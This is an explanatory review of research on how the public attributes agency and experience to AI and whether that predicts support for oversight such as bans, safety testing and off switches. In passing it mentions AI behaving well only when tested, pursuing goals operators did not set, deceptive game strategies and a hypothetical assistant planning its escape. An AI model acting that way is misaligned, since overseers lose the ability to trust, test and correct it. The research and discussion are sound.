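# Public attributions of agency and experience to AI, and their effect on support for oversight

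## What do "agency", "experience" and "support for oversight" mean?

Mind perception is the judgement that another being has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Psychologists usually divide these capacities into agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, choose and pursue goals. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, for example pain, pleasure or fear. People make both judgements about AI systems. Support for oversight means wanting control over AI through measures such as bans, mandatory safety tests and off switches. Researchers have begun to ask whether people who see more agency or experience in AI also support more oversight.

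Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, gave each of 45 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of three descriptions of a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. In the agency version, the computer had self-control, could plan ahead and acted independently. In the experience version, it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third, it was merely powerful. The feeling computer averaged 3.27 on a five-point scale of unease, the planning computer 1.36 and the merely powerful computer 1.22. People might want oversight of either of the first two, since a machine that plans may pursue something its owners dislike and a frightened machine might behave unpredictably, although the frightened machine might also deserve kindness more than control. But Gray and Wegner asked only how uneasy the computer made people, and someone can be uneasy about a machine without wanting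 a law against it.

People now describe real AI systems in terms of both agency and experience. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on a poll of American voters, relays the argument from supporters of regulation that the most advanced models already pursue goals their operators did not set. Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, called a system card, includes a heading on "distress on task failure".

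### The 2007 survey

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, gave "agency" and "experience" their present use. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that people judge minds on a single scale, from less mind to more. The psychologists presented 13 characters on a website. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with its gaze, face, posture and babbling.

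Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, rating all 78 pairs on a five-point scale. For example, they rated whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee. Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, most of whom had arrived through links on other psychology websites. The respondents were self-selected, 64% female and 78% white, with an average age of 30.

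Averaging the answers produced a table with a row for each character and a column for each capacity. Factor analysis works out how few underlying scales, called factors, are needed to reproduce such a table. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, the two columns carry much the same information, and one factor can represent both. The procedure finds the factor that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible, then a second, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Gray and colleagues kept every factor that explained more variation than a single capacity would by itself. Two factors met this criterion, explaining 88% and 8% of the variation.

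They then rotated the pair, turning the axes until each capacity lined up as closely as possible with one of them. A capacity's loading shows how closely it follows an axis, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match. These are some of the loadings that Gray and colleagues published:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Pleasure | .85 | .51 |
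| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

The psychologists chose the names for the two axes by looking at the capacities in each. They used Experience for the eleven that ranged from hunger to joy, and Agency for the seven that ranged from self-control to thought. They printed the 88% beside Experience, which can mislead because that figure describes the axis before rotation, when it was close to a general measure of having a mind at all. After rotation, each axis accounts for about 48% of the variation, calculated by squaring and adding the published loadings. Other researchers have since proposed one, three or five dimensions.

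Adult humans scored high on both agency and experience, and the dead woman scored low on both. The baby was seen as having experience but little agency, and God as having agency but little experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that the robot's agency fell between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and that its experience was about that of a dead person.

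Researchers still use the 2007 items. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, used them to measure how people saw AI in general before talking to an AI companion, and how they saw that companion afterwards. Ladak and colleagues cut the list to four questions, on planning, self-control, pain and pleasure, each answered on a slider from 0 to 100. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes four similar questions about the chatbots participants use in their own lives. The sliders give a score for ChatGPT on its own, whereas the 2007 method could only place Kismet relative to the other twelve characters.

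### Responsibility and protection

Gray and colleagues also asked for moral judgements about the characters and reported the results as correlations. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from 1, when they move perfectly in step, through 0, when they have no straight-line relation, to −1, when one rises exactly as the other falls. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked the same Americans twice, about four months apart, what impact AI would have on the country, and found a correlation of 0.64 between the two sets of answers. Most people stayed near their earlier view, but a fair number moved.

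Respondents to the 2007 survey judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, and which it would be more painful to harm. Answers about punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while answers about harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. People hold a being responsible to the extent that they think it can plan and restrain itself, and they want to protect it from harm to the extent that they think it can feel. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, Kurt Gray compared the link between agency and blame to the insanity defence in criminal law. The link between experience and protection underlies moral consideration, the belief that a being's treatment matters for its own sake.

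These correlations are not enough to predict that people who see agency in AI will want it controlled, or that people who see experience in it will want it protected. They were calculated across 13 characters, from a frog to God, and describe which kinds of being people blame or spare. They don't show whether someone who sees more agency in a chatbot than a neighbour does will also want it more tightly regulated. Gray and colleagues briefly compared groups of people and found that Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. But that was one of 23 significant results among 234 tests, where chance alone would produce about 12.

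### Autonomy, goals, sentience and consciousness

Surveys and news stories about AI tend to use other words, which only partly match the two dimensions.

Goal-directedness is the least demanding part of agency, and people can attribute it to a machine without attributing much else. A thing is goal-directed if its behaviour makes sense as an attempt to bring something about, as a chess program's moves make sense as an attempt to win. Theriault and Young (2014), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, note that people can treat a clock or a car as having "its own agenda" while understanding that it may lack what a real mind requires.

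Autonomy is the capacity to set one's own goals and act independently. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, illustrated it with an imaginary assistant called Corion. Unlike a chess program, which only plays chess, the autonomous Corion can leave its task. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat. Autonomy is the closest concept to agency in these experiments, but it is narrower, because the 2007 definition of agency also included memory, communication and telling right from wrong.

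Sentience, which stands in for experience, is the capacity to sense and to have positive or negative feelings. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the same breeze. Lay people separate sentience from autonomy less neatly. When Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rank the capacities that belong to each word, the list for sentience included pain, pleasure and moods, but also self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will, which was on the list for autonomy too.

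Consciousness is the hardest term to classify as either agency or experience. A questionnaire in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) defines it as the capacity for phenomenal experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be the thing, and reserves sentience for experiences that feel good or bad. Under these definitions, a being that saw colours but never felt anything good or bad would be conscious but not sentient. In 2007, the public associated consciousness almost equally with experience and agency, on which it loaded at .71 and .69. A poll in which people call AI "conscious" is therefore weak evidence that they think it can suffer.

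### What counts as support for oversight

Support for oversight is approval of measures that restrict, check or stop AI. Researchers and pollsters have asked about several:

- Bans on building some kind of AI. Pauketat and colleagues average three questions about bans, among them a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and a ban on developing sentience in AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe.
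- Slowdowns, which hold back the pace of development without forbidding it.
- Mandatory testing. In the version from the AI Policy Institute, companies would have to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release.
- A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The AI Policy Institute specified no mechanism, and the phrase could cover anything from cutting a data centre's power to revoking access to a model.
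- Duties and limits on companies, such as security standards and safeguards that keep a model from evading human control.

Other questions mention no particular measure. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government has done too little or too much.

Answers to one of these questions poorly predict answers to another. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 31% of the public agreed with banning AI that has subjective experience, while 66% agreed with regulating it immediately. Someone who believes an AI can suffer might support a ban on building more of them but be reluctant to switch one off. The questions about bans that followed the Corion story have a similar problem, because a reader could find Corion alarming and have no view on AI-enhanced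 humans. Even if the story doesn't change answers to those questions, it may change support for testing or off switches.

Perceived harm, the belief that AI may harm oneself, one's country or future generations, is another separate measure. People who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about the remedy.

### Predicting support and causing it

People who see agency in a machine often see experience in it too, so a plain correlation cannot show which of the two matters. A standardised coefficient helps separate their effects. It is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome differs for each standard deviation of one predictor, with the other predictors held fixed (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of scores from their average). In another experiment, Gray and Wegner showed people a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, then asked how uneasy it made them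 and how much they thought it could feel and plan. The coefficient for experience was 0.42, meaning that among people who gave Kaspar the same agency rating, those who rated its experience one standard deviation higher were on average 0.42 standard deviations more uneasy. The coefficient for agency was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Readers of the autonomous Corion story rated Corion's autonomy at 74.74 out of 100, while readers of a story in which Corion could do nothing by itself rated it at 11.58. The gap is about 63 points and the standard deviation within the groups is about 20, so d is 3.2. This very large effect is unsurprising because Pauketat and colleagues were only checking that people had absorbed what they had just read. Effects on opinions are usually far smaller. If d is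 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the higher-scoring group is above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Neither number establishes a cause by itself. In the Kaspar study, seeing feelings in the robot predicted unease, but people who already felt uneasy may have read feelings into it. Surveys about policy have the same problem. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. Fear may have led them to want rules, or a general distrust of new technology may have produced both answers.

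Gray and Wegner acknowledged this limit and randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of the Delta-Cray supercomputer. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the text, so a reliable difference in unease must come from the text. However, experimenters cannot directly control what people perceive, and a description meant to change one perception may also change the other. Describing Delta-Cray as having feelings did not change ratings of its agency, and describing it as able to plan did not change ratings of its experience. But people who read that Corion was autonomous also came to see it as more sentient, so any change in their opinions could have come through either perception.

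## Do people separate an AI's goals from its feelings?

If a story about an autonomous AI also makes readers think the AI is more sentient, they may not perceive its autonomy and sentience separately. Psychologists can test this by asking people about many mental capacities and seeing which answers rise and fall together. In the studies so far, people reliably distinguish how capable an AI is from whether it has its own goals, but they distinguish its goals from its feelings less reliably. The distinction between capability and goals matters for research on oversight because "agency" can mean either, and people may fear a capable machine that does what they want much less than one with its own plans.

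### Comparing beings and comparing capacities

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argued that psychologists had misread the 2007 survey behind the two dimensions. Each respondent had compared the 13 characters on a single capacity, such as joy or pain. The average rankings for joy and pain were similar, so the analysis grouped the two capacities under the same factor. But no respondent had considered joy and pain together, and the rankings could match even if nobody believed the two were connected.

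Weisman and colleagues asked participants to rate characters on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first study, 405 American adults each rated either a beetle or a robot. The psychologists chose these two because people disagree about what beetles and robots can do, and factor analysis can't find patterns if everyone gives the top rating for every capacity, as they might for an adult human. They then repeated the study with another 406 people, had 400 rate the beetle and the robot side by side, and had 431 each rate one of 21 things, ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

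All four studies produced three factors, which Weisman and colleagues named body, heart and mind. Body included hunger, pain and tiredness. Heart included embarrassment, pride and guilt, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong. Mind included seeing, remembering, communicating and working towards a goal. The seven capacities that had made up agency in 2007 were now divided between heart and mind.

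Free will, which most people would also count as agency, fell mainly under body, with loadings in the first study of .71 on body, .35 on heart and .09 on mind. Working towards a goal fell mainly under mind (.62), with loadings of .17 on heart and .09 on body. Participants readily accepted that robots could see things and sense temperatures, but rejected the idea that robots had free will or could tell right from wrong.

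The choice of characters probably explains part of the result for free will. "Doing computations" loaded at −.73 on body, so people who thought a character could calculate tended to think it could not get hungry. Robots calculate and beetles eat, so the body factor partly separates machines from animals. Free will may have loaded on the same factor as hunger because people attribute both to beetles and neither to robots. In the study of 21 things, which covered a wider range of characters, free will was spread more evenly across body, heart and mind, at .60, .42 and .38. When Weisman and colleagues analysed the beetle and robot ratings separately, the division that appeared most reliably within each was between emotions and perception.

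Even so, when Weisman and colleagues repeated the original 2007 survey with 248 people, they found two dimensions very similar to agency and experience. They found roughly these two dimensions again when 549 people compared the same 13 characters on the new list of 40 capacities. The difference therefore came from the task, not the longer list. People seem to use something like agency and experience when they compare kinds of being, and a finer division when they think about what one being can do. Researchers studying how people see ChatGPT usually ask about it alone, so the finer division is more relevant to them.

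### How the questions shape the answer

Factor analysis can only group the questions that researchers ask. In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) pointed out that the 2007 list had no questions about perception and covered some categories with a single question. The list's agency dimension also combined planning and self-control, which are plainly agentic, with memory and recognising emotions, which are less obviously so.

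Malle wrote longer lists of capacities. In the first of several studies, 148 undergraduates each rated one of 16 agents, which included a rabbit, a robot, a city council and a large company, on 28 capacities. Malle used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. In this method, the researcher shuffles the real answers at random hundreds of times, which destroys any true relation between them, and records how large a factor chance alone produces. The researcher then keeps only the factors in the real data that are larger than that.

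Malle kept three factors. One, which he called affect, closely resembled experience. Agency split into the other two: "moral and mental regulation", which covered holding values, deliberating, choosing and planning, and "reality interaction", which covered perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. When Malle allowed the factors to overlap, the two agency factors correlated at .42, so people who credited an agent with one also tended to credit it with the other. The same three factors appeared when 415 people rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 capacities.

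The number of factors can depend on the question. In the last study, Malle asked 304 people what an adult, a toddler or a robot is capable of, and another 159 what they would *want* a home or military robot to be capable of. The first group's answers formed the usual three factors, but the second group's formed five, with negative feelings separate from positive and social ones, and morality separate from understanding other minds. A likely reason is that someone may want a robot that can feel gratitude but not one that can suffer.

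The count of five also depended on Malle's judgement. Parallel analysis had recommended three factors for the desired capacities too, but the three-factor version mixed items that had been separate in every other study, and Malle could not interpret it. Where planning falls also depends on the researcher's choices. It grouped with values and morality in Malle's first study, while "working towards a goal" grouped with seeing and hearing in Weisman and colleagues' work. Malle attributes some of the differences between the two sets of factors to the choice of items.

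Ladak and colleagues, who used the two-dimensional model to study AI systems, note that studies have replicated it for robots. But a robot in a photograph, or a hypothetical robot helper, is a poor substitute for a chatbot that people use every day. Neither Malle nor Weisman and colleagues set out to study the capacities that most worry AI safety researchers, such as seeking power.

### Fourteen capacities of language models

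Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) did ask about such capacities, in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. Between May and July 2023, they asked 1,099 Americans to what extent current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had each of 14 capacities, some of them taken from a 2022 paper on AI alignment by Ngo and colleagues. The survey was a one-off supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run among US adults since 2021.

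Pauketat and colleagues then compared models with one, two and three factors:

| Factors | Chi-square | TLI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,651 | 0.78 | 0.174 |
| Two | 1,034 | 0.90 | 0.117 |
| Three | 257 | 0.97 | 0.060 |

All three statistics compare the correlations that a model predicts with those in the data. Chi-square measures the total mismatch, so lower is better, but adding a factor always reduces it. The other two statistics therefore take the model's complexity into account. The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the 14 answers are unrelated, and 0.90 or more counts as good. The root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how badly the model fits, and 0.08 or less counts as good. A model with a single scale, from less mind to more, fitted badly. The two-factor model only just met the TLI standard and missed the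 RMSEA standard, while the three-factor model met both comfortably. Parallel analysis also favoured three factors.

These are the loadings for the three-factor model:

| Capacity | Cognitive-relational | Self-direction | Affective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining human-safe goals | .87 | −.12 | .11 |
| Being rational | .85 | −.02 | −.01 |
| Being friendly with humans | .85 | −.03 | .02 |
| Thinking analytically | .79 | .21 | −.31 |
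| Upholding human values | .73 | −.02 | .24 |
| Understanding human values | .72 | .00 | .26 |
| Situational awareness | .66 | .26 | .02 |
| Controlling themselves | .50 | .32 | .05 |
| Self-awareness | .39 | .38 | .25 |
| Seeking power | −.11 | .86 | .02 |
| Having their own motivations | .03 | .85 | .06 |
| Deciding their own goals | .12 | .74 | .09 |
| Having feelings | .17 | .25 | .67 |
| Experiencing emotions | .21 | .24 | .64 |

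The cognitive-relational factor combines competence with cooperation. People who thought language models were rational also tended to think them friendly and safe. The second group, self-direction, covers having one's own motivations, deciding one's own goals and seeking power, and it barely overlaps with competence. Feelings form a third group. Pauketat and colleagues observe that people linked friendliness more closely to analytical thinking than to having feelings, so they could see a chatbot as friendly without thinking it felt affection.

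Two capacities did not fit neatly into one factor. Self-awareness was divided among all three. Self-control had been the purest marker of agency in 2007, but in language models it was grouped mainly with competence and cooperation and only partly with self-direction. The term is ambiguous when applied to a machine, because an AI that "controls itself" might be restraining itself or might be free of anyone else's control.

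The three factors are less secure than they look from the fit statistics. The affective factor rests on two questions, about "having feelings" and "experiencing emotions", which mean almost the same thing, so answers to them would be expected to correlate. Neither question mentions pain or pleasure. The other two factors may partly reflect whether people like AI. Someone with a generally good opinion of chatbots might agree that they are rational, friendly and have safe goals, and deny that they seek power, without having thought about minds at all. That explanation works less well for "having their own motivations", which is not obviously a criticism.

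The responses also date from 2023, when most people knew language models as programs that answered questions. Companies now sell these models as agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. People who watch a model carry out such a task may connect competence with self-direction more than the 2023 respondents did.

### Newer studies of language models

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey that asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI about 40 capacities of language models. The capacities came from two earlier studies, one of them by Weisman and colleagues. The researchers chose the number of factors using a criterion that penalises unnecessary ones, and arrived at three, which they called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

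Chen and colleagues' participants divided the capacities usually grouped under agency between cognition and emotion. They treated reasoning, knowing, remembering and having intelligence as cognitive, but grouped having intentions, free will and beliefs with the emotions. They therefore separated thinking from wanting, as the AIMS respondents had, but did not separate wanting from feeling.

One possible explanation is that people gave many of the human-like capacities the lowest rating. On a scale from 1 to 7, cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12. If most people answer 1 to both "having free will" and "feeling love", the correlation between the two depends largely on the minority who think that language models have rich inner lives, and they may well rate both highly. The mix of questions also matters, because a few questions about will are less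 likely to form a separate factor when the list includes many emotions. Pauketat and colleagues, by contrast, asked three questions about self-direction and only two about feelings.

Researchers have not settled whether people see an AI's goals and its feelings as separate. The AIMS supplement found that they were separate, and Malle's studies of other kinds of agent also found choosing and deliberating to be separate from affect. Chen and colleagues found goals and feelings grouped together, and Weisman and colleagues found free will grouped with hunger. All four found some division between knowing or remembering things and having a will of one's own.

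Social psychologists have long described how people judge one another using two dimensions, warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can act on it). In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in large language models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), researchers in China, report that people judge language models on the same two dimensions. Competence took priority in these judgements, whereas warmth usually does when people judge each other. Both made people like the models more and want to keep using them, but competence was the better predictor of continued use, and warmth was the better predictor of liking.

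Warmth is different from experience, since a person can find an assistant well-meaning without believing that it feels anything. But Wu and colleagues' result suggests that the large cognitive-relational factor in the AIMS supplement, on which friendliness and rationality loaded equally, could split. With more questions about each trait, American respondents might also have separated an AI's good intentions from its abilities.

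The two original dimensions, agency and experience, can still be useful for prediction. In Banks and Li's experiment with an AI companion, people who already saw more agency in AI thought the companion had more potential to inspire and improve them, while people who saw more experience in AI thought the companion was better able to share a moment and feel in tune with them. The two scores evidently measured different things. But Banks and Li adopted the two-dimensional model without testing it against others. Answers to their agency questions were consistent (reliability was .81, where 1 is perfect), but a scale can reach that level even if its questions form two distinct clusters.

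### What an averaged score can hide

Perceived competence and self-direction could plausibly have opposite effects on fear. People may fear an AI less if they think it is rational, friendly and committed to human values, and more if they think it seeks power. Pauketat and colleagues raised the possibility that self-direction is tied to fears about AI autonomy and left it for future research. The effect of competence is harder to guess, because the same ability can reassure people who see the AI as an ally and alarm those who see it as an opponent. For example, respondents grouped situational awareness with friendliness, but safety researchers worry that a model aware of its situation could tell when it was being tested and behave well only then.

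If the two perceptions have opposite effects, averaging them into one score will hide those effects. Suppose fear of AI falls by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived competence and cooperation, and rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of perceived self-direction. An equally weighted average of the two would have no correlation with fear, and a researcher might conclude that people's views of AI minds were unrelated to their fear.

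An unequal average can mislead in another way. Pauketat and colleagues combined all 14 capacities into one index of mind perception. Eight belong mainly to the cognitive-relational factor and only three to self-direction. If self-awareness and the two questions about feelings are left out, an index of the other 11 would correlate with fear at about −0.18, given the same imaginary effects and assuming that the two perceptions are unrelated and that answers within each group move together perfectly. Seeing more mind in AI would appear to go with less fear, even though, in this example, people who saw an AI with goals of its own were more afraid.

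In the real data, people with higher scores on the index perceived less threat from AI. But most of the index measures competence and cooperation, including whether a model keeps to "human-safe goals", so this result is close to finding that people who think AI is safe feel less threatened by it. It does not show how threatened people feel when they think an AI chooses its own goals.

The older scales also don't cover whose goals a being pursues. This is true of all seven agency items from 2007 and of the two agency questions that Ladak and colleagues kept, on planning and self-control. An assistant that plans a holiday exactly as requested and one that secretly plans its own escape could both score high. The story about the autonomous Corion, which abandons its assigned task, comes closer to self-direction.

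## How much agency and experience do people see in today's AI?

When Americans rate particular AI systems on a scale, they give them some agency and very little experience. In answers to other kinds of question, the share of people who see some consciousness or feeling in a chatbot ranges from about one in ten to more than half, depending on the wording. Most of these figures predate the wide use of AI agents, so they reflect past opinion better than current opinion.

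### Ratings of 14 AI systems

Ladak and colleagues published the broadest comparison in April 2025. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and kept the 975 who passed every attention check. Each person rated a random half of 26 entities: 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock and an ant to a corporation and an adult human. A picture and a two-sentence description accompanied each one. Besides the questions on planning, self-control, pain and pleasure, participants answered two about moral responsibility (for example, how responsible the entity would be for a bad outcome) and two about moral consideration (for example, how wrong it would be to harm it). These are the average scores at each extreme, out of 100:

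| Measure | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest object | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral responsibility | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla car, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral consideration | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation board game Diplomacy, had an agency score statistically indistinguishable from a chicken's or a toddler's, but every AI scored below an ant. Scores for experience were lower and closer together. ChatGPT's did not differ reliably from a rock's, and even Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch, scored far below an ant.

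The three chatbots in the study, ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa, scored in the middle of the AIs on agency, with no reliable differences between them. Replika, a companion chatbot, scored slightly higher than the other two on experience. The robots' scores varied widely. Jennie scored lowest of any AI on agency and highest on experience, the humanoid robot Sophia scored near the top on both, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored near the bottom on both. Tesla's self-driving car scored slightly higher than the chatbots on agency and about as low as ChatGPT on experience, but participants gave it more moral responsibility than any other AI, about as much as they gave a chimpanzee.

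Cicero had the most perceived agency but came third from the bottom on responsibility, so perceived agency can't explain the car's responsibility score. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking about how much harm a system could do, since a car can cause a serious accident. Across the 14 AIs, ratings of agency and experience together explained only 11% of the variation in responsibility, and the two mattered about equally. Ten more points of agency went with 2.8 more points of responsibility, and ten more points of experience with 2.6. In the 2007 survey, by contrast, judgements about punishment were closely related to agency but hardly at all to experience.

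Participants were unfamiliar with several of the systems, so they may have been rating the descriptions. They read that Cicero could "use deceptive strategies", which implies planning. AgentGPT, the system in the study closest to today's agents, was described as a program that carries out tasks autonomously by breaking them into subtasks. It scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT on agency.

### Belief in sentient AI since 2021

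The AIMS survey asked more directly whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. The Sentience Institute ran the first wave with 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compared that wave with the 2023 wave, in which 18.8% answered yes. That share had not changed significantly since 2021, although people rated AI's mental capacities higher in 2023 on scales from 0 to 100.

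In November and December 2024, for *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis put the same questions to 1,099 people from panels run by Ipsos and other companies and to 1,510 people from Prolific. The first group matched the US population on age, sex, race, region, education and income.

| Does sentient AI exist now? | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
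| 2023, national sample | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| 2024, national sample | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| 2024, Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% |

The national figure fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, but the margin of error for 2024 alone is about two points, so the fall may be due to chance. Chatbots improved a great deal over the same period and many more people used them, but belief in sentient AI did not rise. Pauketat (2026) mentioned in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the institute had run another wave in 2025, but did not give any results.

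Nearly four in ten Americans were unsure in both 2023 and 2024 whether any existing AI is sentient. Excluding them would raise the share who said yes in 2024 from 17% to 27%. In the national sample, 40% were also unsure whether sentient AI is possible at all, while 35% thought it was and 25% did not.

The gap between the two 2024 samples also matters for interpreting Ladak and colleagues' study, which used Prolific. On an AIMS index of perceived mind that runs from 0 to 100, the national sample averaged 45.61 and the Prolific sample 40.62. The general public may therefore see somewhat more mind in those 14 systems than Ladak and colleagues' participants did, but the size of the difference is uncertain because their study used different questions.

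### Probabilities

In May 2024, between the 2023 and 2024 AIMS waves, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for probabilities instead. The results appear in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The questionnaire's definition of subjective experience covered both perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. These are the median estimates that an AI with subjective experience would exist by each date:

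| Date | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

Half the public thought there was at most a 5% chance that AI already had subjective experience. The average was higher, at 16%, because a minority gave much higher estimates. A minority of high estimates also raised the researchers' average, to 12%. Both groups rated their confidence in their forecasts at just over 50 out of 100.

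Dreksler and colleagues asked other respondents to name the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, rather than a probability for each date. The public's median answers were 2030, 2050 and 2075. The 2075 answer is hard to reconcile with the table, where the public gave a probability of only 60% by 2100. The reversed question did not let anyone answer "never". On a separate question, the public's median estimate was a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and someone who believes that can't consistently give a 90% chance by any date. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, the two versions of the question did not produce significantly different median forecasts, so the problem seems to be mainly with the 90% question.

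### Why the figures differ so much

The largest figures come from studies that count any degree of attribution. According to Comșa's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming (2024) found that a majority of people in the United States attributed some possibility of phenomenal consciousness to large language models such as ChatGPT. This is compatible with the AIMS figures, and even with the narrower finding by Anthis and colleagues that only 10% of people thought ChatGPT itself was sentient, because a person can accept the possibility without believing that ChatGPT is sentient.

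The same belief can produce different survey results depending on how the question is asked. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT has experiences will probably answer "no" or "not sure" when asked whether it is sentient. Asked for a probability, they will give an answer that matches the public's median in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. On a scale that starts at "definitely not conscious", they may choose a point just above the bottom, and a researcher can then count them among those who see some possibility of consciousness.

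Ratings just above the bottom of a scale may mean very little. Ladak and colleagues' participants gave a dinner plate an average of 3.64 out of 100 for the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, though few people can seriously believe that plates suffer. Comșa also cites Scott and colleagues (2023), who found that a majority of users attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. A scale is more useful for comparing systems, with the plate or vacuum cleaner as a baseline, than for counting how many people believe a system has experiences.

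Yes-or-no questions have the opposite weakness, because they miss changes in belief that aren't enough to make people say yes. If a typical respondent's estimate of the chance that AI is sentient rose from 5% to 25%, the average on a scale would rise, but most people would still answer "no" or "not sure". Something like this may have happened between 2021 and 2023, when AIMS respondents gave higher ratings to AI's mental capacities but were no more likely to say that sentient AI existed.

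Answers also depend on which AI the question asks about. In 2023, one in five people thought that some AI was sentient, twice as many as thought ChatGPT was, because a respondent can believe that a sentient AI exists without being able to name it. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked what technology first came to mind at the mention of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% thought of robots and science fiction. A person picturing a film robot and a person picturing ChatGPT may answer a general question about "AI" differently even if they agree about both. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) asked about a much broader category, and found that 68% of Americans agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Someone who thinks that animals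 have feelings but robots don't could agree with that statement.

People can also attribute consciousness to a chatbot without firmly believing it is conscious. Comșa separates explicit beliefs from "a vague feeling that there is a mind behind the scenes". A philosophical paper, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), classifies the mental states behind these attributions, then discusses whether people are to blame for them. A survey answer rarely shows which state a respondent is in. Someone who thanks a chatbot and feels that it has moods may still, on reflection, answer "no" when asked whether it is conscious.

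### Polls from 2026

Two polls from spring 2026 are more recent, but neither used the standard questions about agency and experience. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes. About 27% of the online adults they screened met that description. Among the users surveyed, 60% agreed that AI "has the capacity to think and reason" and 22% disagreed. They were almost evenly split on whether it "cares about my well-being", with 36% agreeing and 35% disagreeing, while 42% agreed that AI makes judgements about right and wrong.

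Even people who confide in AI are more willing to say that it thinks than that it cares. Still, the 36% who said it cares about their well-being is far more than the 10% of all adults who thought in 2023 that ChatGPT was sentient. Both the groups and the questions were very different, though. People who say a chatbot "cares about my well-being" may mean that it has warm feelings, or only that it behaves considerately.

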